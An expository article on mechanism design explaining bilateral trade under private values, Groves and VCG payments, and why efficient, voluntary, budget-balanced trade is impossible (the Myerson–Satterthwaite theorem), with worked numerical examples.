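# Groves mechanisms and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem: budget balance against voluntary participation in bilateral trade

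## One seller, one buyer and two private values

Bilateral trade, the smallest possible market, has one seller who owns a single indivisible good and one potential buyer. Each privately knows what the good is worth to them. House sales, patent sales and the sale of a company to its only plausible buyer roughly fit this description. If both values were public, the two could trade at some price in between whenever the buyer valued the good more, and they would disagree only about the price. When the values are private, that disagreement can prevent the trade. A seller does better by sounding reluctant and a buyer by sounding indifferent, but if both do this, they may walk away from a deal that would have helped them both.

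The problem belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with choosing the rules of a market, auction or negotiation. Economists in this field study what any set of rules could achieve when people use their private information to their own advantage. Most later work on bilateral trade starts from the model in Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983).

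### The model and the gains at stake

The good is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. The seller's value has distribution F_S on the interval [s_min, s_max] and the buyer's has distribution F_B on [b_min, b_max], with positive densities throughout both intervals. Both traders know both distributions, but each knows only their own value. The values are independent, so a seller who learns s learns nothing about b.

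Utility is linear in money. A buyer who gets the good at price p gains b − p, a seller who gives it up at that price gains p − s, and both judge a gamble by their expected gain. Moving a dollar from buyer to seller therefore changes how the total gain is divided but not its size, so we can ask who should hold the good before settling who pays what.

The gains from trade are b − s when the good changes hands and zero otherwise. Trade is efficient, or first best, if the good changes hands exactly when b exceeds s. The expected gains are then E[max(b − s, 0)].

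In the running example, the two values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. A buyer with value b gains from trade only with sellers whose value s is below b, so the expected gain from trade given b is b²/2. Averaging over b gives 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite's figures give the same result, since the buyer has the higher value half the time and the average gap is then 1/3.

Efficiency matters when a government privatises an asset, because resale may not correct a sale to the wrong firm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, rejects the argument that the firm that values the asset most could simply buy it later, since this ignores private information.

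One simple rule is to post a price of 1/2 in advance and let the two trade only if both accept it. This rule misses some beneficial trades. A seller with value 0.6 and a buyer with value 0.9 will not trade, although a trade would create gains of 0.3. In the uniform example, both sides accept with probability 1/4, and the average gap between their values is then 1/2, so the posted price yields expected gains of 1/8, which is a quarter less than the first best. The posted price has no other defect, which makes it useful below.

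### Honest reporting

A direct mechanism replaces the offers, counter-offers, deadlines and bluffs of real bargaining with one confidential report of value from each trader to a mediator. The mediator then applies three functions that everyone knew beforehand: x(s,b), the probability of trade; p_B(s,b), the buyer's payment; and p_S(s,b), the seller's receipt. If both traders report honestly, the buyer gains b·x(s,b) − p_B(s,b) and the seller gains p_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b), relative to a payoff of zero without trade.

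Nothing so far gives the buyer or seller a reason to report their value honestly. Suppose the mediator gives the good to whoever reports the higher value and, if there is a trade, has the buyer pay their own report to the seller. This trade rule is efficient if both reports are honest, but an honest buyer pays exactly what the good is worth to them and gains nothing. In the uniform example, a buyer with value b who reports r instead trades with probability r (the chance that an honest seller's value is below r) and gains b − r from the trade. The expected gain r(b − r) is largest at r = b/2, so every buyer reports half their value. The seller has no reason to lie here, since their report affects whether trade happens but not the price. Trade now happens only when s is below b/2, so some efficient trades are lost and the expected gains from trade fall from 1/6 to 1/8.

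A seller can still gain by lying when the price is set halfway between the two reports. In an example from Myerson (2007), *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, the good is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, each with probability one half. If the buyer is honest, a seller with value $0 who reports it truthfully sells at $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If the same seller claims $80, only the $100 buyer will trade, so the seller receives $90 half the time, for an average of $45.

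The requirement that rules this out is incentive compatibility, and it comes in two strengths.

- A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if honesty is best whatever the other trader reports. For the buyer, this means b·x(s,b) − p_B(s,b) ≥ b·x(s,r) − p_B(s,r) for every value b, every false report r and every seller's report s. The seller's condition mirrors it.
- A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is best on average, given that the other trader is honest. The buyer's inequality then needs to hold only after averaging both sides over s.

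Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility implies Bayesian incentive compatibility, since an inequality that holds for every s also holds on average. A variant of the posted price shows that the converse fails. Suppose a buyer who asks for the good must pay 1/4 in advance, with no refund. If the seller is willing to sell at 1/2, the mediator hands over the good and pays the seller 1/2. A seller whose value is uniformly distributed is willing half the time, so the buyer expects to gain b/2 − 1/4 from paying. Paying is worthwhile exactly when b is at least 1/2, so honesty is optimal on average. But a buyer who knew that the seller would refuse would rather deny interest and keep the money. The prepaid scheme is therefore Bayesian but not dominant-strategy incentive compatible, while the ordinary posted price is both.

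On its own, the Bayesian notion does not allow far more than the dominant-strategy notion. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, prove that with linear utilities and independent values, every Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type of each trader the same expected utility and yields the same expected surplus. The ordinary posted price is such a counterpart of the prepaid scheme. However, the equivalence concerns averages, and the two notions differ again once the budget has to balance for each pair of values.

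### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism with the same outcomes. An analysis limited to direct mechanisms therefore also covers haggling procedures in which the traders bluff. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the decade.

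In an equilibrium of any bargaining game, the buyer's strategy depends on the buyer's value b, and the seller's strategy depends on the seller's value s. Suppose a mediator instead collects reports of b and s, works out what traders with the reported values would have done in the equilibrium, and imposes the result. Reporting a false value r to the mediator then has the same effect as playing the original game the way a buyer with value r plays it. Doing so would not have made the buyer better off in the equilibrium, so misreporting to the mediator doesn't either. The direct mechanism produces the same trades and payments as the equilibrium, so it also satisfies any participation or budget condition that the equilibrium satisfied.

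In the earlier example, the buyer pays their own report and therefore halves it. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the mediator asks the buyer for b, halves it, and arranges a trade at price b/2 whenever b/2 exceeds s. The buyer can now report honestly because the mediator does the halving, but the same trades are lost. The revelation principle lets economists search a small, orderly set of mechanisms instead of every conceivable negotiation, though it does not improve any mechanism.

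The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out a well-known limit of the revelation principle, which is that the same rules can have several equilibria, some of them bad. Myerson's split-the-difference plan has three. In one, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. In another, the roles are reversed. In the third, each trader who is eager to deal bluffs with probability 0.6. Each equilibrium corresponds to a different honest mechanism. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends a mechanism, because the traders might settle on the wrong equilibrium. It doesn't weaken impossibility results, because if no honest direct mechanism can achieve an outcome, no equilibrium of any game can achieve it either.

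### Voluntary participation

If the law required the owner to sell and the buyer to buy at a price of 1/2, whatever their values, neither could gain by lying, because their reports wouldn't affect the outcome. The budget would also balance, since the seller would receive exactly what the buyer paid. But a seller with value 0.9 would lose 0.4 and a buyer with value 0.2 would lose 0.3, so either would refuse to take part if they could. Myerson interprets the participation conditions as property rights. The seller may keep the good and the buyer may keep the money, so a mechanism must leave each at least as well off as they would be without trading.

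How demanding the condition is depends on what the traders know when they decide.

- Ex ante individual rationality: each trader expects to lose nothing, on average over both values, before learning their own.
- Interim individual rationality: each trader, knowing their own value but not the other's, expects to lose nothing. For the buyer this means that the average of b·x(s,b) − p_B(s,b) over s is at least zero for every b, and for the seller that the average of p_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b) over b is at least zero for every s.
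- Ex post individual rationality: neither trader loses, whatever the two values turn out to be.

Ex post implies interim, and interim implies ex ante, because each step only averages over more cases. (The same three stages serve for judging welfare, and Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, sort concepts of efficiency by them.)

The compulsory sale satisfies ex ante individual rationality but not the interim condition. In the uniform example the average value on each side is 1/2, so traders who do not yet know their own values expect to break even. Once they know them, every seller with a value above 1/2 and every buyer with a value below 1/2 expects to lose. The prepaid scheme satisfies the interim condition but not the ex post one. A buyer with value 0.9 expects to gain 0.2 and joins willingly, but loses 1/4 whenever the seller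 turns out to be unwilling to sell.

Myerson and Satterthwaite impose the interim participation constraint and explicitly do not impose the ex post one. This fits the setting they describe. People bargaining over a house already know what it is worth to them, so a promise that the scheme is fair on average across all the values they might have had is of little use. They can still accept some risk about the other side's value.

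### Whose money

The remaining requirement is that the mechanism use no outside money, which is easy to overlook because ordinary bargaining satisfies it automatically. A mediator with enough money can subsidize a good deal of trade. Suppose the mediator offers the seller 3/4 and charges the buyer only 1/4, with trade whenever both accept. Each accepts with probability 3/4, honesty is a dominant strategy, and participation is voluntary. The gains from trade rise to 9/64, slightly above the 1/8 from the posted price, even though some trades now move the good to the person who values it less. But the mediator loses 1/2 on every trade, or 9/32 on average, which exceeds the entire first-best gains. Groves payments, which secure efficient trade and honest reporting exactly, also need outside money in this setting.

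Budget balance rules out such subsidies. Versions of the condition differ in whether they allow a surplus and whether they must hold for each pair of values or only on average.

| | Ex ante (on average over both values) | Ex post (for every pair of values) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | E[p_B(s,b)] ≥ E[p_S(s,b)] | p_B(s,b) ≥ p_S(s,b) |
| Strong | E[p_B(s,b)] = E[p_S(s,b)] | p_B(s,b) = p_S(s,b) |

Strong balance implies weak balance, and ex post balance implies ex ante balance. Strong ex post balance is therefore the most demanding of the four conditions and weak ex ante balance the least. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, argue that weak balance captures the essential requirement that nobody outside the trade has to finance it. Under weak balance, the buyer may pay more than the seller receives. Neither trader receives the difference,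 and economists who count only the traders' welfare treat it as money burned.

Ex ante budget balance requires a mediator who is willing to lose money on individual trades. In the prepaid scheme, the mediator collects 1/4 with probability 1/2 and pays out 1/2 with probability 1/4, so expected receipts and expected payments are both 1/8. But the mediator loses 1/4 whenever trade occurs. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) makes a related point, that when traders meet repeatedly, ex ante balance relies on a very strong form of commitment by the intermediary.

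With independent values and interim participation, all this matters less than one would expect. Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, give a simple proof that ex ante and ex post balance are then equivalent, and Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, state the version that matters here: a trade rule that is feasible with weak ex ante balance is also feasible with strong ex post balance. For two traders the conversion takes one line. Write P_B(b) for what a buyer with value b pays on average, and P_S(s) for what a seller with value s receives on average. Then replace both payments by a single transfer from buyer to seller:

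p(s,b) = P_B(b) + P_S(s) − E[P_S(s)].

The last two terms cancel when averaged over s, so the buyer still pays P_B(b) on average. The seller receives, on average over b, P_S(s) plus the nonnegative surplus that the mediator used to keep. Neither trader's incentives have changed, and the budget now balances exactly for every pair of values.

Converting weak budget balance to strong balance can leave the buyer owing money even when no trade occurs, so ex post individual rationality can fail. Truthful reporting is also optimal only on average over the other trader's possible values. Dominant-strategy mechanisms cannot always be converted this way, so the choice between weak and strong balance matters for them.

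In *Towards Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Wang calls a mechanism "truthful" if it satisfies the usual combination of Bayesian incentive compatibility, interim individual rationality and weak ex ante budget balance. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no mechanism that is truthful in this sense can be efficient if the two ranges of values overlap and every value in them is possible. By the revelation principle, under the same conditions on values, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure can be efficient if the traders are free to refuse the procedure and no outsider subsidises it.

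## How Groves payments make honesty optimal

The posted price of 1/2 keeps both traders honest but prevents some efficient trades. An efficient rule has to respond more closely to what people report, and Groves payments keep people honest under such a rule by giving each person a stake in everyone else's gain. The construction works for any number of people and any kind of decision, and is no harder in general than for two traders.

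### The payments and the proof

Suppose n agents face a set of possible decisions, and decision d is worth v_i(d) to agent i. In bilateral trade, the two decisions are to trade, which is worth b to the buyer and −s to the seller, and not to trade, which is worth zero to both. Each agent reports to a mediator a value r_i(d) for every decision, honestly or not.

1. Choose the decision d* with the highest total reported value, r_1(d) + … + r_n(d).
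2. Pay each agent i the amount t_i = Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*) + h_i(r_{−i}).

The sum runs over every agent except i, and r_{−i} stands for those agents' reports. A negative t_i is a charge. The term h_i can be any function that depends only on the others' reports. Each choice of h_1, …, h_n gives one Groves mechanism, and together these mechanisms form the Groves family.

To see why honesty is optimal, add the payment to what the decision is worth to agent i. The total is

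v_i(d*) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*) + h_i(r_{−i}).

Agent i's report cannot change the last term and can change the rest only by changing d*. Agent i therefore wants the mediator to choose the d that maximizes v_i(d) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d). The mediator maximizes r_i(d) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d). If agent i reports honestly, the two sums are the same, so the mediator picks the decision that agent i would have picked, and no other report can give agent i a higher payoff.

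The proof holds whether or not the others report truthfully, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If everyone is honest, d* also maximizes the total true value, so the decision is efficient. UBC's lecture slides *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism* point out that an agent's report affects the outcome and other agents' payments, but affects the agent's own payment only through the outcome.

The proof requires utility to be linear in money. Otherwise, the sum agent i cares about would differ from the sum the mediator maximizes.

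### Charging for harm

The simplest Groves mechanism sets every h_i to zero, but this is very expensive for the mediator. Each agent receives a payment equal to everyone else's total value, so the mediator pays out n − 1 times the total value of the decision. The h terms allow the mediator to recover some of this money without changing anyone's incentives.

The pivot mechanism takes back the most that the others could have had if the mediator had ignored agent i altogether: h_i = −max_d Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d). Agent i then pays

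max_d Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d) − Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*).

The first term is what the others would have got from the decision that suits them best, and the second is what they get from the decision actually taken. The difference is the loss that agent i's presence causes them. It cannot be negative, so this mechanism never pays anyone and never runs a deficit. Only a pivotal agent, one whose report changes the decision, pays anything.

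This choice of h_i follows from two requirements, that participation is voluntary and that the mediator pays no one merely for taking part. The first prevents the mediator from charging an agent who doesn't care which decision it takes, and the second prevents it from paying that agent. The agent's payment must then be zero, which forces h_i to take the pivot form. Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020), a set of lecture notes, derives the pivot rule from the same two requirements.

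Three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Carla, are considering a shared playground. It would cost 120, split equally, and it is worth 70 to Ana, 60 to Ben and 5 to Carla. After paying a share of 40, Ana would be 30 better off, Ben 20 better off and Carla 35 worse off. They report these net values to the mediator.

| | Value | Net value after cost share | Others' total net value if built | Pivot charge | Final gain |
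|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 | −15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Carla | 5 | −35 | 50 | 0 | −35 |

The net values add up to 15, so the neighbours should build. Without Ana, the other two would lose 15 between them and would not build, so Ana is pivotal and pays 15. Ben is pivotal too and pays 5. Carla is not, since the playground goes ahead with or without her report.

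None of them can gain by being the only one to lie. If Ana exaggerates, nothing changes for her. If she claims a net value below 15, she stops the project and loses her gain of 15. Carla could stop it by claiming to lose more than 50, but she would then be pivotal and would have to pay the 50 that Ana and Ben would have gained, which is more than the loss of 35 she would avoid.

The mediator collects 140 and spends 120. Returning the remaining 20 in equal parts would remove the incentive to be honest. If Carla claimed to lose 45 instead of 35, the neighbours would still build, but Ana's charge would rise to 25 and Ben's to 15. Carla's third of the surplus would double, from about 6.7 to about 13.3. Any refund to Carla must therefore not depend on her own report.

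The proof covers only people who lie alone, so the pivot mechanism can fail when people coordinate their lies. In the example, if Ana and Ben agreed to report net values of 100 each, neither would be pivotal, so neither would pay a charge.

The other is that Carla ends up 35 worse off, and would refuse to take part if she could. The pivot mechanism leaves nobody worse off when no decision has a negative value for anyone, as in an ordinary auction, but the playground harms Carla. Suppose the playground needed her consent and, for all the mediator knew, she might lose 50 or more from it. A payment of 35 would compensate her, but the mediator learns that figure only from her report and so cannot base the payment on it. To make sure she never loses, whatever her true value, the mediator has to set her h term to at least zero, which means paying her at least 50 if the playground goes ahead. Ana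 and Ben pay only 20, so the mediator is short by at least 30. A seller who may refuse to sell is in Carla's position, which is why bilateral trade runs a deficit.

Identical reports can therefore produce a surplus of 20 or a deficit of 30, depending on h. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) describes both problems for Groves mechanisms in general. Money may flow in from outside to cover a deficit, or a surplus may flow out to others, which leaves the agents with less.

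### Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

Economists often call the pivot mechanism VCG, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The three worked on different problems, and Vickrey's was the closest to bilateral trade. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), he considered a market with too few buyers and sellers for anyone to take the price as given. He imagined a public agency that buys everything the sellers produce and resells it to the buyers. The agency aims to trade at the competitive price, but it has to work out that price from reports of supply and demand that the traders have an incentive to distort.

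Vickrey proposed paying sellers more than the competitive price. For each successive unit, a seller receives the price that would have prevailed if that seller had stopped at that unit while everyone else behaved competitively. Buyers pay less than the competitive price, based on a symmetrical calculation. Traders then gain nothing by misreporting, and the allocation is efficient.

But the agency pays out more than it takes in. Vickrey regarded this as the scheme's basic drawback and doubted that anyone could ever justify carrying it out in full, given what it costs to raise public money. He also noticed that firms could get better terms by merging. He reported that every cheaper variant he tried either needed outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to lie again. He didn't prove that this had to happen, but his observation is a good description of what the later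 impossibility results would prove.

Vickrey had more success with the sale of a single object. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid exactly what the object is worth to them. Bidding less can only lose them a profitable purchase, and bidding more can only win them an unprofitable one. This is the pivot rule again, because the winner pays the runner-up's value for the object, which is what the runner-up loses by the winner's presence. Vickrey pointed out that honest bidding would no longer be optimal if the winner paid the third-highest bid, since bidders would then bid more than their values. The second-price rule also saves bidders the expense of guessing what their rivals will do.

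Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, studies goods that everyone shares, where people understate their demand in the hope that others will pay. In his scheme, the government first assigns each person a price per unit, so that the assigned prices add up to the marginal cost. Anyone who reports no demand is treated as valuing each unit at their assigned price. A person who reports a demand, and so raises or lowers output, pays or receives the difference between the cost of the extra units and what everyone else has offered for them. The equal cost shares in the playground example correspond to Clarke's assigned prices.

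Clarke showed that the contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it, but he thought the excess would hardly matter in practice. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, he estimated it at D²/(2(n − 1)) of the total cost, where n is the number of people and D is the typical proportional gap between a person's assigned price and the marginal cost that the others' offers leave uncovered. With a gap of ten percent and more than ten people, the excess is at most 0.05 percent of the cost. The three neighbours overpay by a sixth because there are few of them, their tastes differ widely, and they can only build or not build, whereas Clarke's participants can adjust the quantity. His estimate therefore offers little reassurance to two people bargaining over one house.

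*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies how to pay the managers of a conglomerate's divisions. The divisions are connected only through head office decisions that affect them all, such as how to share out a scarce resource. Each manager knows things about their own division that the head office does not. A manager paid only on their own division's profit may send the head office false information to get more of the resource.

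Groves proposed that each division keep its own profit and receive a payment from the head office. The payment equals the profit that the head office expects the other divisions to make, based on all the messages it has received, minus a constant. He proved that managers then send accurate information and make the right decisions, if conditions in one division carry no information about conditions in another.

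Groves compares his rule with sharing the firm's total profit, which would also work if the head office could observe that profit. One manager's bad decision lowers everyone's pay under profit sharing but not under Groves's rule, because his rule bases each manager's pay on the results the head office expected from the others rather than their actual results. A colleague's misleading message can still affect a manager's pay under both schemes. Groves also shows that his payments amount to charging each division for the resource, generally at different prices. Identical divisions all face the same price schedule, with a quantity discount.

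Groves's principle was new in its generality. It applied to any decision with separable effects, whereas Vickrey and Clarke had each devised a scheme for a particular kind of market. His original result establishes only Bayesian incentive compatibility. According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Groves and Martin Loeb showed in 1975 that honesty is a dominant strategy when agents can report their preferences in full, and Clarke had already proved this for preferences that vary along a single dimension.

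Groves did not require the payments to sum to any particular total. A head office can absorb the resulting surplus or deficit, but a buyer and a seller trading on their own have no third party to do this.

### Why no other payments will do

The budget problem would be less serious if payments outside the Groves family also secured honesty and efficiency. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that when agents can have any preferences, or any continuous ones, every efficient mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy belongs to the Groves family. But a designer usually knows more about agents' preferences than this. The buyer in bilateral trade, for instance, cares only about getting the good, and their value lies in a known range. With fewer possible types, there are fewer lies to deter,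 so other payments might also work.

If trade is efficient and honesty is optimal for the buyer, trading must cost the buyer exactly the seller's report, s, more than not trading. Suppose s lies inside the buyer's range. Efficiency requires trade when the buyer's value b is above s and no trade when b is below it. The buyer can face only two payments, p_1 with trade and p_0 without, because if two reports led to the same outcome at different payments, any buyer who wanted that outcome would send the cheaper one. A buyer with a value just above s must prefer trading, so p_1 − p_0 can be no more than that value. A buyer with a value just below s must prefer not trading, so p_1 − p_0 can be no less than that value. Both bounds hold for values arbitrarily close to s, so p_1 − p_0 = s.

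Trading must therefore cost the buyer exactly s more than not trading. Only the level p_0 remains free, and it can depend on s but not on b. The resulting payment is a Groves payment with h_B(s) = −p_0.

Holmström extended the result to any "smoothly connected" domain. Roughly, this means that a path of possible valuations joins any two valuations an agent might have, and the value of each decision changes differentiably along the path. Every convex set of valuations qualifies, because mixing the two end points in changing proportions gives such a path. The intervals [s_min, s_max] and [b_min, b_max] are convex, so the theorem covers both traders.

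His proof starts from a Groves payment and adds an extra amount g, which might depend on agent i's own report. Suppose that honesty is optimal both with g and without it. Now let agent i's true valuation change slightly along the smooth path, while the others' reports stay fixed. The change affects an honest agent's utility in two ways: the chosen decision is now worth a little more or less to them, and they send a slightly different report. Since the honest report was already the best one, the second effect vanishes for small changes. Utility therefore changes at the rate at which the value of the chosen decision changes. That rate is the same with and without g, because the decision is the same. Two utilities that always change at the same rate differ by a constant, so g is constant along the path. It cannot depend on agent i's report after all, and we can absorb it into h_i. (Most of the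 work in Holmström's proof goes into showing that this reasoning survives points where the decision jumps.)

The argument fails if there are gaps between the possible values. Lecture notes from Brown University give the example of an auction in which all values are whole numbers. The winner could then pay the second-highest bid plus 1/2, and honesty would remain optimal, because nobody has a value in the gap where the extra 1/2 would matter.

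Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2007), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, give a test that covers both cases and also applies to inefficient decision rules. For two outcomes, say winning and losing, the test compares two numbers while holding the others' reports fixed. The first is the smallest amount by which any winning type prefers winning to losing, and the second is the smallest amount by which any losing type prefers losing to winning. The payments are unique up to a constant exactly when these numbers add up to zero. (With more outcomes, the test also has to consider indirect routes from one outcome to another.) In bilateral trade the numbers are s and −s, which add up to zero. In the whole-number auction, if the highest rival bid is k, they are k + 1 and −k, and their sum, 1, is the width of the range in which the price can vary.

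They also prove that when the number of outcomes is finite, the result requires only continuous valuations and a connected set of types, not smoothness. Allowing kinks in the traders' valuations therefore does not make efficient trade of a single good possible.

Holmström's counterexample shows that, with a continuum of decisions, kinks in valuations can allow a scheme outside the Groves family to make honesty a dominant strategy. Two agents must choose a number d between 0 and 1. The first agent's valuation has a kink at their own type x_1, so the total value comes to a sharp point at d = x_1. Holmström increases that agent's Groves payment by a bonus proportional to the reported x_1. The new scheme is outside the Groves family because the bonus depends on the agent's own report, but honesty is still a dominant strategy.

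For example, suppose the total value falls by 1 for each unit of distance between d and x_1, and the bonus is 1/2 per unit reported. Overstating x_1 by 0.1 gains 0.05 from the bonus but loses 0.1 in total value. If the peak were rounded, with a loss equal to the square of the error, the same lie would lose only 0.01 and would be profitable. In Holmström's example, smoothness fails at only one point for each decision, which suggests that his condition is not far from the best possible.

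This condition is still stronger than necessary, since some kinks are harmless. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, found a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient, given standard assumptions about the rest of the problem. It restricts the one-sided directional derivatives of the valuations, which are the rates at which an agent's value for a decision changes as their type moves slightly in a given direction. The same condition determines whether payoffs are unique up to a constant for rules that maximize a weighted sum of values plus a fixed bonus for each decision. Efficient rules are a special case of these.

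Groves payments need not add up to zero. Holmström showed that narrowing the range of preferences does not usually make available any alternatives that avoid this problem, and he called his theorem a negative result. A mediator who wants efficient trade between one seller and one buyer, with honesty as a dominant strategy, can therefore choose only the function h_B of the seller's report and the function h_S of the buyer's report. Requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility gives the mediator more freedom over individual payments but, when values are independent, none over their averages.

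## Why the payments run a deficit when one side owns the good

The pivot rule charges each trader the loss that their presence causes the other, so the mediator compares the outcome with what would happen if that trader were absent. Without the buyer, the seller would keep the good, so if the two trade, the buyer pays s, the good's worth to the seller. Without the seller, there would be no good to trade. The seller's presence therefore brings the buyer a good worth b, so the seller's charge is −b and the mediator pays the seller b. If b is below s, the seller keeps the good and nobody pays anything.

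The playground mechanism never paid anyone, because the mediator could still build the playground without Ana. In bilateral trade, an owner who leaves takes the good with them. The mediator is using the Groves mechanism with h_B and h_S both zero.

Suppose the good is worth s = 0.3 to the seller and b = 0.8 to the buyer. The buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so each gains 0.5. The trade creates only 0.5 in total, so the mediator has to supply the other 0.5. In general, the mediator loses b − s on every trade. Under the pivot rule, each trader receives the gain that their presence adds. Neither can create any gain without the other, so each receives the full b − s, and together they receive twice the gain from trade.

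The expected deficit therefore equals the first-best gains from trade, which are 1/6 in the uniform example. The loss on a single trade can be much larger. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) point out in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* that it reaches 1 when the good is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to the buyer.

### Exact balance fails even when participation is compulsory

The mediator can still adjust the two free terms, h_B(s) and h_S(b). The deficit for a given pair of values is then

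max(b − s, 0) + h_B(s) + h_S(b).

Suppose the traders have no right to refuse, so the mediator can choose any h_B and h_S. The budget balances exactly for every pair of values only if max(b − s, 0) is the sum of a function of b and a function of s. Four pairs of values are enough to rule this out. The table gives the gain from trade for each.

| | Buyer's value 0.4 | Buyer's value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
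| Seller's value 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Seller's value 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the gain were a sum of this kind, raising the buyer's value from 0.4 to 0.8 would add the same amount in both rows. It adds 0.4 in the first row and 0.2 in the second, so no choice of h_B and h_S can balance the budget in all four cases. The same argument works whenever the two ranges of values overlap. If the buyer always valued the good more than the seller did, the gain would be b − s, which is a sum of the required kind.

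Avoiding a deficit is easy when participation is compulsory. In the uniform example, the mediator could charge each trader a fixed fee of 1/2 on top of the pivot payments and would never lose money. But the mediator would keep 5/6 on average, five times the average gains from trade. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, cite Green and Laffont's general result that efficient dominant-strategy mechanisms cannot always balance the budget. They contrast these with Bayesian mechanisms, which can balance the budget exactly if participation is compulsory.

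### The good as common property

Now suppose nobody owns the good. The seller holds it but has no more right to it than the buyer, and the mediator gives it to whoever values it more. If the seller were absent, the good would still be there and the buyer could have it for nothing. A seller who keeps the good therefore deprives the buyer of b and has to pay b, while a seller who gives it up causes no loss and receives nothing. The buyer's payment is the same as before, so whoever gets the good pays the other's value for it, as in Vickrey's second-price auction. The mediator collects min(s,b), which averages 1/3 in the uniform example.

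These payments leave the seller worse off than if they kept the good and paid nothing. If the seller values the good at 0.3 and the buyer values it at 0.8, the seller gives it up and receives nothing. If the values are reversed, the seller keeps the good but pays 0.3. The seller loses 0.3 in both cases, which is the amount the mediator collects. The buyer gains as much as under the original payments. A seller with a legal right to the good would refuse these terms.

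To respect that right, the mediator has to improve the seller's terms by b, whether or not trade occurs. A seller who trades receives b instead of nothing, and a seller who keeps the good pays nothing instead of b. In the uniform example, this costs 1/2 on average, but the mediator collects only 1/3, leaving a shortfall of 1/6. The deficit therefore comes from respecting ownership, since the mediator can get honest reports and an efficient allocation at a profit when nobody owns the good.

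Krishna and Perry prove that if agents give up nothing by taking part and no outcome has a negative value for anyone, some Bayesian mechanism is efficient, voluntary and exactly balanced. They give the example of a company that has to divide scarce resources among its divisions. (When each side owns part of the good, the answer depends on the shares.)

### Other ranges of values

The mediator is more generous than necessary in paying the seller b and charging the buyer only s if it knows that some values are impossible. Suppose the seller's value is uniform on [0,1] and the buyer's is uniform on [0.5,1.5]. If the seller reports 0.2, the mediator can charge the buyer 0.5, because every possible buyer is willing to pay that much. If the buyer reports 1.3, the mediator can pay the seller 1, because every possible seller would accept it. With both changes, the mediator loses 0.5 on this trade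 instead of 1.1.

In general, when trade occurs, the buyer pays max(s, b_min) and the seller receives min(b, s_max). These are still Groves payments, since each adjustment depends only on the other trader's report. Krishna and Perry derive them from a modified pivot rule, which compares each trader with the type most reluctant to take part instead of with an absent trader. In bilateral trade, the most reluctant types are a buyer with value b_min and a seller with value s_max. Both gain zero on average, so the mediator cannot worsen the terms without making them refuse to take part.

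The expected deficit has a simple formula when the two ranges overlap. If trade occurs, the mediator loses

min(b, s_max) − max(s, b_min).

The deficit is the length of the interval of prices that lie both between s and b and within the overlap. If b is below s, no price is both above s and below b, so the length and the deficit are both zero. The expected deficit is therefore the expected length of this interval.

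A given price t belongs to the interval if the seller's value is below t and the buyer's value is above it. The values are independent, so this happens with probability F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)). Adding up these probabilities over all prices in the overlap gives the expected length:

expected deficit = ∫ F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt.

The integrand is also the probability that both traders would accept a posted price of t, so the prices that both are most likely to accept contribute most to the deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the same integral is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient and voluntary trade possible, even under Bayesian incentive compatibility.

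In the running example, the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, as before. In the next table, the seller's value stays uniform on [0,1] while the buyer's range moves upwards.

| Buyer's value uniform on | Expected gains from trade | Expected deficit |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | 0.521 | 0.271 |
| [0.9, 1.9] | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| [1, 2] | 1 | 0 |
| [2, 3] | 2 | −1 |

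The deficit at first grows as the buyer's range moves up, because efficient trades become more common. But the gains from trade grow faster, so the deficit as a share of the gains falls from all of them to about half, and then to a tenth. The deficit reaches zero when the bottom of the buyer's range meets the top of the seller's.

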